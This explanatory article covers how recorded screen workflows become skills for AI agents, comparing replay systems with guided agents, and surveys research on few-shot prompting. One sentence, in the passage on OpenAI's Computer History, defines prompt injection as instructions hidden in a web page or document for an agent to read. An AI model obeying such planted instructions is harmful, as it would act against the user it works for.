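Skills written by the small model barely changed GPT-5.5's average score, though they helped it complete 25 tasks in full instead of 15, so it must have gained little or nothing on the other tasks and may have lost partial credit on some. Skills GPT-5.5 wrote itself raised its average by almost ten points more. Who wrote the skill mattered much less for the small model. A company that had a strong model write skills for a cheap one to save money would see a real improvement, but the cheap model would still complete only 9 of the 64 tasks, because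 good instructions don't make up for trouble operating the software.

### Which parts of the recording mattered

Work2Skill's developers also removed parts of the evidence and had GPT-5.5 write the MyPCBench skills again. Without the still pictures, the average score fell by 10.63 points, to about what GPT-5.5 had scored with no skill. Removing the control names taken from the accessibility tree lowered the score by at least 5 points. Removing the keystroke log, along with the notes the recorder had used it to add to pictures, caused the largest drop in completed tasks, from 31 to 17.

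The agent also did better with a written list of actions and control names than with the video alone, although it did best with the full evidence. This supports using the accessibility tree, at least in applications that provide one, because a model given only video has to infer information that the computer already had.

Letting the agent choose its order of inspection mattered less. The developers gave the same model the same evidence, tools and writing policy, but a prompt that set a fixed sequence of stages. The agent could still look at more evidence when something was unclear. Its skills scored 81.30, about 4 points below those from the freer version, which used 12.7 per cent more tokens. Most of the 10.54-point gain therefore remained. Much of Work2Skill's advantage over the older pipelines probably comes from its evidence and writing policy, and a smaller part from letting the agent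 choose where to look.

### The privacy cost of recording

The keystroke result is awkward because keystrokes are among the most sensitive things a computer can record. Work2Skill's own recorder leaves full keystroke capture off by default and records only that the user typed something. Pictures of the screen matter just as much to the quality of a skill, and they also capture anything else that is visible, which could include a message about a colleague's sick leave that appears while the employee files her taxi receipt.

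Anthropic warns that Claude captures everything on the screen for the whole session, along with anything the user says. It tells people to close files and conversations they don't want recorded and not to type passwords. Anthropic does not keep the video and audio after Claude has reviewed them, but a set of screenshots remains in the task until the user deletes it. OpenAI advises people to use realistic inputs while avoiding secrets and sensitive data, and to stop as soon as the workflow is complete. The advice on inputs is hard to follow for expenses, payroll or medical appointments, where realistic inputs are usually sensitive. An old receipt would help, but demonstrating "Submit" with it would file the expense again.

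The finished skill can also contain private details, such as her staff number or her manager's name, which anyone she shares it with will receive. Reading the draft before saving it lets her remove these details as well as catch wrong rules.

In August, OpenAI added Computer History, a feature that tracks the user's activity for much longer. It logs clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps, and turns them into a searchable timeline, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle*. ChatGPT may then suggest making a skill out of work the user keeps repeating. Eager detected repetition in the same way in 1991, but only inside HyperCard, while Computer History covers whichever apps and websites the user allows. The feature is off by default, and it reached Europe on 20 August, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT can now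 log your Mac activity in Europe*.

Computer History takes no screenshots and records no sound, whereas Chronicle, the experiment it replaced, relied on screenshots. The Mac keeps the logged events for up to 48 hours, and OpenAI says it processes them on its servers without retaining them or training on them. The resulting memory files stay on the Mac until the user deletes them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* emphasized that these files are unencrypted plain text. OpenAI also warns of a higher risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or document that the agent will read.

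A user who records herself filing one expense can clear her screen first and check the result a minute later. If a log runs all day, she has to remember to pause it. OpenAI recommends pausing it whenever she communicates with people who have not expressly agreed to be recorded, which in an office could be most of the day.

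## Following a recorded workflow on a live screen

When the employee's next receipt arrives, a system can replay her recorded actions in the same order, filling in the new file, amount and date. Or it can give the recording as guidance to an agent that looks at the screen and chooses every action itself, as agents do when they follow a skill.

The choice between a replay system and an agent hardly matters while the expense system looks as it did when the workflow was recorded in March. Suppose it now opens with a notice about a new travel policy that covers the "New expense" button. The recording has no step for closing a notice, so a replay system has to stop, while an agent can close the notice and carry on. But the same flexibility means the agent can also skip a step or click "Save draft" instead of "Submit", and it may do this on one run and not on the next.

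### GPA: the same steps, aimed at the current screen

*GPA* (Zhao, Liew and colleagues, 2026) argues for replaying recorded workflows. GPA (GUI Process Automation) is a research prototype from Salesforce that learns a workflow from one demonstration. Its developers object to using agents for critical company work because an agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, so it may do a task correctly nine times and click the wrong thing on the tenth. Older robotic process automation avoids this problem by following fixed steps, but it breaks when a layout changes. GPA keeps the fixed steps and tries to find each control more reliably.

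While the user does the task, GPA saves a screenshot with every action. It detects the icons and text in each screenshot and stores the element the user clicked along with several nearby elements. After the recording, a language model describes the steps and marks the values that should vary, so that "type 38" becomes "type {{amount}}". Smaller models on the user's computer then run the workflow without a language model, so no screenshots leave the machine during a run.

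To find "Submit" on a new screen, GPA first looks for an element that resembles the recorded one. It accepts the best match if that element's similarity score is above 0.9 and no other element has a score close to it. Scores of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.30 pass this test, but 0.92, 0.90 and 0.30 don't, because the top two scores are too close.

If the direct match fails, GPA uses the neighbouring elements. It guesses that the button is at (x, y) and that the window has stretched by a factor of a horizontally and b vertically. If a neighbour was r pixels to the right of the button and s pixels below it in the recording, it should now be at

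(x + a·r, y + b·s)

For example, suppose "Save draft" was 120 pixels to the left of "Submit" at the same height, so r = −120 and s = 0. If the window is now 1.5 times as wide and one guess places "Submit" at (900, 640), then "Save draft" should be at (720, 640). Finding it there supports the guess. GPA tests many guesses at once and gradually concentrates on those that fit, giving more weight to close neighbours than to distant ones. It can therefore pick out the checkbox next to the word "Edit", for example, from a column of identical checkboxes.

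Before it acts, GPA computes a confidence score:

C = (how well the neighbours fit) × (how closely the guesses agree)

C is high only when both factors are high. If the neighbours fit at 0.9 but the guesses have a spread of about 100 pixels, the second factor can be as low as 0.12, which makes C about 0.11. When C is below a threshold, GPA waits a second and checks the screen again, and after a limited number of attempts it reports a failure. CoScripter, by contrast, clicked a different link when it could not find "Health".

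### What the GPA pilot measured

In a pilot study, Zhao and colleagues compared GPA with an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 16 desktop tasks, including booking a flight, submitting a reimbursement and filling in forms in business software. The Gemini agent received the same demonstrations, converted to text, so the study compared replaying a demonstration with using it as guidance.

| Tasks | Average steps | GPA: success, time | Gemini: success, time |
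| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 shorter tasks | 10.8 | 100%, 18 s | 93.2%, 211 s |
| 11 longer tasks | 27.3 | 100%, 41 s | 87.6%, 383 s |

GPA was about ten times as fast. The developers attribute Gemini's lower success on the longer tasks to small risks that accumulate with every step. The numbers are consistent with this explanation, since an agent that gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time would complete 27 steps without a mistake about 87 per cent of the time.

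The pilot is small, and GPA's developers chose the tasks, all of which a fixed sequence of actions could complete. They don't describe any redesign of the applications between the recording and the runs, so the perfect score is weak evidence that GPA can handle a changed interface. The pilot does show that when the steps don't need to change, a capable agent with a good description of them can still be slower and less reliable than replay.

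GPA can't make decisions, as its developers acknowledge. If the employee types the date of an expense into a text field, GPA can type a new one. If she picks it from a calendar, GPA works only for the date in the recording, because the number of clicks needed to reach another month depends on which month the calendar is showing. GPA also couldn't decide that a lunch belongs under "Meals". The 410-euro taxi ride would cause a worse error. A larger amount barely changes the form's appearance, so GPA would match "Submit" with high confidence and click it without a manager's approval.

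Salesforce's *From One Demo to Reliable Automation* emphasizes that GPA is deterministic, which matters when an auditor asks why a process took a particular action. "Deterministic" describes the order of the steps better than the search for each control. The search uses random guesses, so two runs on an ambiguous screen could end differently unless the software also uses a fixed random seed. Predictable behaviour is useful even when it is wrong, because an error that occurs on every run is easier to find and fix than one that occurs only occasionally.

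### The Instruction Agent: written steps with a check after each

An agent can follow a recorded sequence closely while deciding for itself how to carry out each step. *Instruction Agent* (Li, Hultquist and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from Microsoft. The paper cites two earlier studies in which agents did not benefit from expert demonstrations inserted directly into their prompts. The Microsoft system first converts the demonstration to written instructions.

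Much as in ShowUI-Aloha, a model (here OpenAI's GPT-4o) describes each action from the input log and marked screenshots. It also includes the action's effect so that the agent can check for it, as in "click the Windows Start icon to open the Windows Start menu".

The agent then works through the list. At each step, the model UI-TARS-1.5 finds the coordinates of the control, and GPT-4o writes a line of code that performs the action. GPT-4o also compares screenshots taken before and after the action to judge whether it had the intended effect. If it did, the agent goes on to the next instruction.

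If a step fails, the system tries to return to the screen before the step, for example by closing a pop-up or going back a page, and then tries the step again. It plans this recovery by comparing the current screenshot with the saved one. After a few failed attempts, it stops or asks a person for help. Recovery is itself a task for an agent, but Li and colleagues argue that a misclick usually leaves the agent only an action or two from where it should be. That argument doesn't cover actions with effects outside the screen, such as submitting an expense, which going back a page doesn't undo.

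Li and colleagues tested the Instruction Agent on OSWorld. They drew 20 tasks at random from the 130, out of 369, that three leading open-source agents had all failed. Human annotators recorded a demonstration of each. The agent completed 12 of the 20, or 60 per cent. Without the recovery component it completed nine, and without recovery or checking it completed eight.

The other agents score zero on these tasks because Li and colleagues selected tasks they had failed without demonstrations. The results suggest that a written plan from a person who knew the task made many of these tasks solvable. One of the three failing agents was UI-TARS-1.5, and a small version of the same model was good enough to find the controls once it had the plan. In many of the tasks that the agent with the plan still failed, it clicked in the wrong place despite having correct instructions. The components are now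 old, so the 60 per cent result is a poor guide to what the method could achieve in 2026. The benefit of checking and recovery is also uncertain, because it was measured as a difference of only four tasks.

### UI-Mate: stages, tests and a pointer

The Instruction Agent expects one action after another in the recorded order. An agent that runs on UI-Mate, Tencent's open model, has more freedom. *UI-Mate* defines a demonstration d as a list of N subtasks, its term for subgoals:

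d = (s₁, …, s_N), where sₙ = (ℓₙ, vₙ, uₙ)

For each subtask, ℓₙ is the goal in words, vₙ is a test of whether it is complete, and uₙ is an ordered list of descriptions of the recorded actions. The descriptions say what a control looks like but leave out its coordinates, so the agent can't replay them even if it tries. The expense recording might become this:

| n | Goal ℓₙ | Completion test vₙ | Recorded actions uₙ |
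| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Start an expense with its receipt | The form shows the receipt's file name | Click "New expense" at the top, choose the file |
| 2 | Fill in the details | Amount, date and category are filled in | Type the amount and date, pick a category |
| 3 | Submit the expense | A confirmation page appears | Click "Submit" below the form |

A pointer nₜ records which subtask is active at step t. The agent receives the view

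gₜ = (ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N; ℓₙ, vₙ, uₙ), with n = nₜ

The model receives text listing the goals of all the subtasks, each marked as done, current or still to come, but it gets the test and recorded actions only for the current subtask. The developers found that when they showed the whole demonstration at once, the model could lose track of its progress and follow steps from a later stage. This matters for long recordings, such as their demonstration in the game-making program Godot, which contains 323 actions in seven subtasks, one of which has 72 recorded steps.

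When the screen meets the current test, the agent issues a special action, SUBTASK_COMPLETE, and the pointer moves:

nₜ₊₁ = min(nₜ + 1, N) if the agent issues SUBTASK_COMPLETE, and nₜ₊₁ = nₜ otherwise

The pointer depends on what the agent sees, not on how many actions it has taken. If the travel-policy notice covers the form, the agent can close it while the pointer stays at 1. If the expense system has already attached the receipt from an email, the agent can move on without uploading anything. Whenever the recording and the live screen differ, the agent should act on what the live screen shows.

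This arrangement is weak in one respect: the agent itself judges whether the test is met. The separate program that checks the final state of the computer only produces a score at the end. The pointer also never moves back in this formalism, so if the agent wrongly declares the details complete, or the category resets after it has moved on, it has to notice the problem from the screen, without the earlier subtask's test and actions in view.

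### Training the agent to check the screen

An agent given a good list of steps can learn to copy the next line without looking at the screen. Copying works during training if every demonstration matches its task, but fails when one doesn't. UI-Mate therefore trains the model on three kinds of example. In most, the demonstration matched the screen and the model had to follow it. In others, some recorded steps did not fit, and the model had to correct them from the screenshot. In the rest, the demonstration had nothing to do with the current state, and the model had to ignore it.

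The developers also removed small actions from the demonstrations used in training, such as scrolling, closing pop-ups and clicking in a field before typing. The model still had to perform these actions, so it could not succeed just by copying, even when the demonstration was right. On real tasks, the trained agent receives the full list of actions for the current subtask. The developers found this worked better than shortening the list, because by then the model had learned to treat it as fallible.

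### Results when the demonstration shows the same task

The developers tested a version of UI-Mate with 27 billion parameters on three sets of tasks, with and without a demonstration. The 33 office tasks come from OSWorkerBench, the developers' own benchmark, and each involves three to five applications. The ten tasks in the GameDev set are very long, and eight of them use Godot. Scores include partial credit and are averaged over several runs of each task.

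| Tasks | Runs per task | Score without | Score with | Better / same / worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33 office tasks | 3 | 67.9 | 81.1 | 28 / 1 / 4 |
| 30 OSWorld tasks | 5 | 40.3 | 65.8 | 18 / 8 / 4 |
| 10 GameDev tasks | 5 | 76.8 | 81.2 | 4 / 3 / 3 |

On the office tasks, strict success, which requires every part of the task to be right, rose from 17.2 to 35.4 per cent, or from 17 to 35 of 99 runs. Even with a demonstration of the same task, the agent left something wrong or unfinished in almost two thirds of its runs.

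Demonstrations helped the agent most visibly by stopping it from finishing too early. In one office task, it had to sort six emails from potential customers, then update records, create calendar events and post messages for each promising one. Without a demonstration, it classified all six correctly but dealt with only one of the two it had marked "Hot" before declaring the task complete. The demonstration showed the same sequence of actions repeated for each customer, though it didn't specify which customers to process. With it, the agent's average score on this task rose from 53 to 98. Across the office tasks, demonstrations increased the average run from 173 steps to 216 because the agent did more of the work.

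A demonstration can also show which of two similar objects to change. In a Godot task, the agent had to set which bullet a game character fires. Without guidance, it chose the right bullet file but attached it to one copy of the character in one level. The task required changing the template the game uses to make every copy, which looks nearly identical on screen. The demonstration showed the user opening the template first, and the guided agent did the same.

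The gain on the OSWorld tasks is the largest but the least representative. The developers chose 30 tasks that UI-Mate had failed and a stronger agent could solve, so demonstrations were unusually likely to help. Even so, when the developers reran the tasks without demonstrations, UI-Mate completed six of them in all five runs. The comparison uses these new runs, so the 25-point gain is not just the result of bad luck in the original selection. But the gain can't be added to UI-Mate's score of 77 per cent on the whole benchmark, because the agent could already do most of those tasks.

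With demonstrations, the agent went from failing every run to succeeding in every run on four OSWorld tasks. On another task, it went from five successes to five failures, and on three more it got worse by smaller amounts. The developers suggest that a demonstration can do harm when the agent misapplies it or when it conflicts with the screen. Five failures out of five are unlikely to be chance, so the agent probably made the same mistake each time by following the demonstration, despite its training to put the screen first.

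Results on GameDev suggest that a model doesn't need special training to use demonstrations in this form. Kimi K2.6, a general-purpose open model, gained 5.0 points, slightly more than UI-Mate's 4.4. The demonstrations came from people, but the developers also supplied online tutorials, which may account for part of both gains.

The demonstrations were better than those most users would record, because an employee recording a task between meetings won't edit the result so carefully. For the other two sets, the demonstrations started as successful runs by a stronger agent. According to the description of the process, human annotators filled in anything missing, removed detours and kept the actions that showed the logic of the task. They also made sure that the demonstrations did not reveal answers, such as the values to enter.

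### Related tasks

In all these results, the agent was given a demonstration of the same task it had to do, with the computer reset to its starting state. The results show how well an agent can use a correct plan, but people who record a task usually want the system to do the next task.

The UI-Mate experiments also do not show whether guidance was necessary. Because the target tasks match the recordings, a robust replay system might have completed many of them too, but the experiments compare guidance with no guidance and not with replay. GPA's pilot does compare guidance with replay, though on tasks that suit replay.

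For a harder test, OSWorkerBench pairs 45 of its tasks with recordings of people doing a related task that has the same general structure but different names, values and starting conditions. The agent can't succeed by repeating what it sees, so it has to work out which parts carry over. UI-Mate reports only a preliminary pilot on ten of these tasks and leaves the full evaluation for later. In the pilot, demonstrations helped on balance once the relevant segment had been repeated to match the number of items in the new task, but performance was too unstable for the developers to claim a result.

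That adjustment is significant. If the employee records herself filing two receipts and then has five to file, the pilot's method requires someone or something to extend the demonstration to five before the agent starts. Working out that a segment should repeat, and how often, is part of the generalization that a user would expect the agent to do. (Work2Skill's skills did help with changed tasks, but those tasks stayed within the same applications.)

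### Combining replay and guidance

Several systems from 2026 combine a fixed procedure with some ability to respond to the screen. *AppAgent-Claw* (2026) stays close to replay. It handles only workflows the user has already demonstrated, to gain control and repeatability, but it counts a step as successful only when the intended effect appears on the screen. GPA checks for readiness before the click, so a click that does nothing may go unnoticed until the next step can't find its target.

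*Syll* (2026) uses the recording as a reference path and to set expectations for what the screen should show. At each point, a component that follows the path signals whether to advance, wait or repair. The agent should wait if a page is slow and make a repair if the travel-policy notice appears. Syll also requires confirmation before actions with outside effects, such as purchases and messages. Requiring it before "Submit" would give the employee a chance to catch the 410-euro taxi ride.

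Another approach is to have an agent work out the task once, then turn its run into a program. *AutoRPA* (2026) translates an agent's clicks into Python code that looks for each control by its text, type and available actions instead of its position. The code can also check whether an action had the expected result and try another operation if it didn't. *EchoPath* (2026) stores action programs and tries to replay them, adapted to the current screen, before planning anything new. Both designs reduce the expensive model's work when a task recurs.

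The time saved can be large. On the longer tasks in its pilot, GPA needed about 1.5 seconds per step, while the Gemini agent needed about 14. UI-Mate reports a median of about three seconds per step for its 27-billion-parameter model on a machine with eight graphics processors. According to the GPA paper, agents typically send screenshots to an outside company. A smaller version of UI-Mate can avoid this because it runs on a single Mac, but it takes 10 to 20 seconds per step, so a 27-step task would take between four and a half and nine minutes.

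Salesforce expects companies to use both methods, with agents handling unfamiliar work and GPA handling the repetitive parts. An agent can call a GPA workflow as a tool. In Salesforce's example, a user asks an assistant in Slack, a workplace chat program, to schedule a meeting. The assistant picks the recorded workflow and supplies the names, date and time. GPA then operates the calendar, repeating the steps for each guest. For expenses, an agent that knew about the 200-euro spending limit could read the receipt and choose the category. If the amount was over the limit, the agent could stop. Otherwise, it could pass the values to GPA to fill in the form.

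## Example outputs in prompts

A recording suits work that people do by clicking. When an employee writes a weekly summary for her manager, a recording would show the text appearing line by line but little about why she wrote it that way. She can instead describe the summary she wants, for example with "Write a short, factual summary of my team's week for my manager, and end with any open questions."

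An agent could follow this description exactly and still return half a page of polite paragraphs, so she adds her last two summaries to the prompt as example outputs.

```
Week of 2 March
Done
- Sent the revised offer to Hartmann.
- Finished the stock count in Lyon, two days late.
Next
- Hartmann decides by Thursday.
Ask
- Who covers support on Friday?
```

```
Week of 9 March
Done
- Hartmann accepted the offer.
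- Moved the Lyon stock to the new warehouse.
Next
- First delivery to Hartmann on Tuesday.
Ask
- Can we hire a driver for April?
```

The samples show much that the description left open. Each has just over 30 words, which is more exact than "short". Both have the same three headings and no greeting, and the first reports a delay without an excuse. Neither mentions a meeting, which is some evidence that she leaves meetings out. The agent can't tell from the samples alone whether she omitted them or had none, but if it sees nine meetings in her calendar for those weeks, it can infer that she omits them.

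The samples also share some features by accident.

| In both samples | What an agent might infer | When it would go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two items under "Done" | Report only two things | The team finishes five jobs |
| One question under "Ask" | Always ask something | She has no questions |
| News about Hartmann | Always mention Hartmann | Nothing happens with Hartmann |
| No serious bad news | Leave bad news out | Hartmann cancels the order |

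Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, tested a similar accident. They imagined an employee who wants a language model to write commands that create storage buckets on Amazon's cloud service. Both of her examples happen to be for people with Japanese names, and both put the bucket in a Japanese data region. When OpenAI's model text-davinci-002 wrote commands for people with other names, it sometimes kept the Japanese region and sometimes switched to another, switching far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek names. Adding one example with a name from a given group almost eliminated the problem for that group. The researchers point out that a user might easily miss such an error in a long command with many settings.

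### Recognizing a task or learning a new one

Putting a few examples in a prompt is called few-shot prompting, and giving only the instruction is called zero-shot prompting. Researchers often call the examples "demonstrations", although most contain only an input and an output, without the steps between them.

The method became widely known in 2020 with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. With examples in its prompt, GPT-3 beat the best earlier results on the language benchmarks LAMBADA and TriviaQA by 18 and 3 per cent respectively, according to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). Nobody had explicitly trained it to learn from examples. On some tasks, however, it did better with no examples than with one or a few.

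A model could use examples in two ways. It may recognize a task it already knows from training. For instance, it has presumably read thousands of status reports, so the employee's samples may only need to show which kind she writes. Or it may learn something new from the examples. If her team lists a job under "Done" only after the customer has signed for it, the model could not infer this from general knowledge of status reports.

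### The Bayesian account

Xie and colleagues developed a theory of the first possibility. They start from the observation that a document usually sticks to one kind of content. To predict the next word well, a model therefore has to work out what kind of document it is reading. They call this hidden property a concept. In their example, the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 rates "Polish" as the most likely next word. The formula is

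p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The first factor is the probability of an output if a particular concept is the right one, and the second is the probability of that concept given the prompt. The integral adds up their product over all concepts.

Suppose the sentences could illustrate only two concepts, nationality or occupation, and the model initially assigns occupation three times the probability of nationality. If each example is ten times as probable under nationality, the odds after one example are 10 to 3 in favour of nationality, a probability of 77 per cent. After two examples they are 100 to 3, or 97 per cent. Each example only lowers the probability of the occupation concept, whereas a version space would drop it at the first contradiction.

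In general, n examples multiply the weight of a wrong concept θ, relative to the right concept θ*, by

exp(n · rₙ(θ)), where rₙ(θ) = (1/n) log [p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*)]

In the nationality example, rₙ is log(1/10), or about −2.3, so two examples reduce the relative weight of the occupation concept by a factor of 100. As long as rₙ stays below some fixed negative number, this weight shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate.

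Xie and colleagues proved that this happens under certain conditions. The model must predict its training text perfectly, and that text must have been generated by a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical process. The right concept must be among those in the training text. Each example must also carry enough information about the concept to outweigh the prompt's unnatural transitions, such as a jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which is rare in biographies. When the concepts are too similar for this, the expected error still falls as each example gets longer. This suggests that a model can learn more from two whole summaries than from two one-word labels.

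They then trained small models on artificial text with this structure. The models learned from examples in their prompts, and learned better with more and longer examples. Removing the hidden concepts from the training text showed that this ability largely depended on them. These experiments show that this mechanism can produce in-context learning, but real training text is much messier, so they don't show that commercial models work this way.

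Later evidence is mixed. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) gave models eight worked examples of inferring a general rule, and found that examples as complex as the test question helped slightly more than simpler ones. According to the paper, this is consistent with the Bayesian account, but most other explanations would predict it too. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a study that counts against the account. When the order of the examples carries no information, any Bayesian learner's current prediction should equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after one more example, and language models failed this test. Other researchers propose that a model's internal calculations resemble a round of training on the examples, although its weights don't change.

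### Random labels and reversed labels

If a model uses examples only to recognize the task, wrong answers in them might do little harm. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* with six language models, the largest being GPT-3. They gave the models 16 examples of a task, such as judging the sentiment of a text, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by at most about 5 points, and by 2.6 points on average in classification tasks. The models still did much better than with no examples.

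Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection lowered it by 3 to 16 points for most of the models tested. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points for models used in the ordinary way. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing what inputs to expect, which answers to choose from and how to lay them out.

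A year later, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers reversed the labels in the prompt, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. They scored answers by the normal labels, so a model that follows the examples should get the test questions wrong. When all the labels were reversed, text-davinci-002's accuracy dropped from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent. Small models hardly changed their answers, and even the largest GPT-3 model only fell to about the level of guessing.

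The two results are compatible. Suppose each correctly labelled review triples the odds of the usual rule and each wrongly labelled one triples the odds of the reversed rule. With 16 random labels, about eight support each rule, so they cancel out and leave the model with its initial odds. With 16 reversed labels, the odds of the reversed rule increase by a factor of 3¹⁶, or about 43 million. The models also differed, since the 2023 paper counts every GPT-3 model as "small" for this purpose, and GPT-3 was the largest model Min and colleagues tested. The Bayesian formula explains why random and reversed labels have different effects, but not why only large models fully adjust to the reversed ones.

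The 2023 experiments also replaced the labels with meaningless words, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. Large models lost little accuracy and small models lost much more, which is further evidence that large models can learn a new mapping. Google's PaLM models got better at learning such mappings after instruction tuning (training on tasks phrased as instructions), but they also became less likely to follow reversed labels. With reversed labels, the original PaLM models' accuracy fell as low as 31 per cent, while the tuned models' accuracy never fell below the level of guessing.

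Other studies have since repeated the reversed-label test. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) again found that larger models were easier to sway, both with and without instruction tuning. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested the open models LLaMa and Falcon, which usually did significantly worse when the labels were reversed. The nearest evidence for a reasoning model is from *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), which found that DeepSeek-R1 readily favoured information in its prompt over its own knowledge when the two conflicted. So a recent model can probably learn the employee's unusual meaning of "Done", provided her examples apply it consistently and include the information about signatures. Mislabelled examples are also more likely to mislead a capable model than the 2022 result suggests.

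### Which of two patterns does a model follow?

Tamkin and colleagues also tested how people and models handle examples that fit two rules. Their benchmark, AmbiBench, has sentences with two features, either of which could determine the label.

| Sentence | Label if the rule is about animals | Label if the rule is about outdoor places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hawk is in the canyon | X | X |
| The director is in the museum | Y | Y |
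| The hiker is in the meadow | Y | X |

The participants saw labels for the first two sentences and had to label the third. When the instruction didn't name the relevant category, people and most models scored about 50 per cent, as they would by guessing. The exception was a task where the label depended on whether the sentence contained a negation such as "is not". Unlike the models, people got this right every time, even though the instruction didn't mention negation. When the instruction named the category, people scored perfectly on five of the six tasks. Two OpenAI models trained on human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close, but the other models did poorly.

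In a second test, people and models saw up to 20 examples one at a time without being told the category. Text-davinci-002 did better than the 96 people, some of whom may have been tired or distracted. All the models did worse than an ideal learner, which would label everything correctly as soon as the examples ruled out one of the two features.

The researchers also asked the two best models to name the hidden category after they had seen all 20 examples. The models sometimes succeeded for religious leaders and proper nouns, but struggled with the other categories even though they labelled the sentences well. So asking them which rule they had inferred would not have been a reliable check.

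Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, used real texts to find out which features models prefer. In one experiment, all the examples with label 1 were positive film reviews and all those with label 0 were negative restaurant reviews. The label could therefore depend on sentiment or on subject. They then tested the models on reviews where the two rules disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews, and measured how often the model f followed a feature h:

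h-accuracy = share of test inputs x for which f(x) = h(x)

Since the two rules always disagree on these inputs, their scores add up to 100 per cent, and a score of 50 per cent means the model followed both equally often. The models followed sentiment much more often than features such as length or punctuation. On tasks that compare two pieces of text, the original GPT-3 tended to use superficial features such as shared words, while text-davinci-002 tended to use the feature that matched the standard task.

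Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the less standard feature. The table shows how often the models followed that feature, averaged over several kinds of text.

| What the researchers changed | GPT-3 (davinci) | text-davinci-002 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Labels that name the feature | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction to use it | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| An explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
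| Half the examples replaced with unambiguous ones | 65.5% | 51.6% |

The last row shows a large difference between the models and FlashFill. Eight of the 16 examples contradicted the wrong rule. That would have eliminated the rule from a version space, but text-davinci-002 still followed it almost half the time. An instruction worked slightly better than the new examples for this model, and explanations worked best. Success also depended on the feature. In one set of texts, labels such as "government" and "fiction" raised the use of genre from 28.7 to 95.5 per cent, while labels naming a sentence's length slightly reduced the use of length.

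For the weekly summary, these results suggest that the employee should write "Leave out 'Ask' if there is nothing to ask" rather than rely on a third sample to show it. However, the models tested date from 2022 or earlier and chose between two labels instead of writing a document. The studies show that models favour some rules over others when several fit the examples, but a 2026 model may favour different rules. Examples can also change which rules a model favours. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which GPT-3 favoured rules where the output rises with the input, until examples shifted it towards other rules.

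In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs of examples but kept every answer correct. One sentiment example became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", with the label "negative". They gave models 32 examples and replaced between a quarter and all of them with sentences like this. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell across model families, sometimes below the level with no examples. The models ranged from Llama 2 to recent ones such as Gemma 4, and the drop was larger for smaller models. Their explanation is that a model that sees many negated sentences may start to reverse the sentiment of plain ones too.

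Qiu and colleagues distinguish an example's correctness from its usefulness, which they define as

usefulness of example i = (error rate without i) − (error rate with i)

where the error rate is for the inputs the user cares about. A correct example can have negative usefulness. If the employee adds her summary from Christmas week, when the office was closed, it will be a true sample of her work but a poor guide to a normal week.

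### Order, selection and long prompts

Early studies found that the order of the examples affected a model's answers. Models also tended to favour the most common label in the prompt and the labels nearest its end. Si and colleagues shuffled their examples and adjusted the label probabilities to reduce these effects.

These problems shrink with longer prompts. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* that models given many examples were less sensitive to random shuffling of those examples, although grouping them by label still hurt performance. On many tasks with a large number of possible labels, performance kept improving up to thousands of examples. Choosing examples similar to the current input helped a lot in short prompts, but less as the number of examples grew. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024),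 which covers 18 datasets, concludes that the main difficulty has shifted from choosing the best examples to collecting enough of them.

More examples don't always help. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, distinguish tasks where a model only needs to find a similar example from tasks where it has to understand all of them. The best of their 12 models handled the first kind in prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, but many models got much worse at the second kind at only 16,000 tokens. A year of the employee's summaries has about 1,700 words, well below either figure. It would probably include weeks with five items under "Done" and none under "Ask", so those accidental patterns would disappear.

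The results of Qiu and colleagues show that the choice of examples still matters for recent models. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) also cites work identifying this choice as the most important factor in how well in-context learning works. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the quality and length of worked examples can substantially change the reasoning scores of base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. There is less evidence about the order of examples. The findings above come from models of 2024 or earlier, so it is unclear how much order still affects models used in 2026.

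### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how a Chinese developer trained one, first on thousands of samples of conversational reasoning and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers evaluated R1 without the usual worked examples because they were concerned that it was sensitive to its prompts and that the examples might lower its scores.

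A similar problem had appeared with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) found that putting five examples in the prompt significantly lowered the model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Across several medical benchmarks, examples made little difference or lowered scores.

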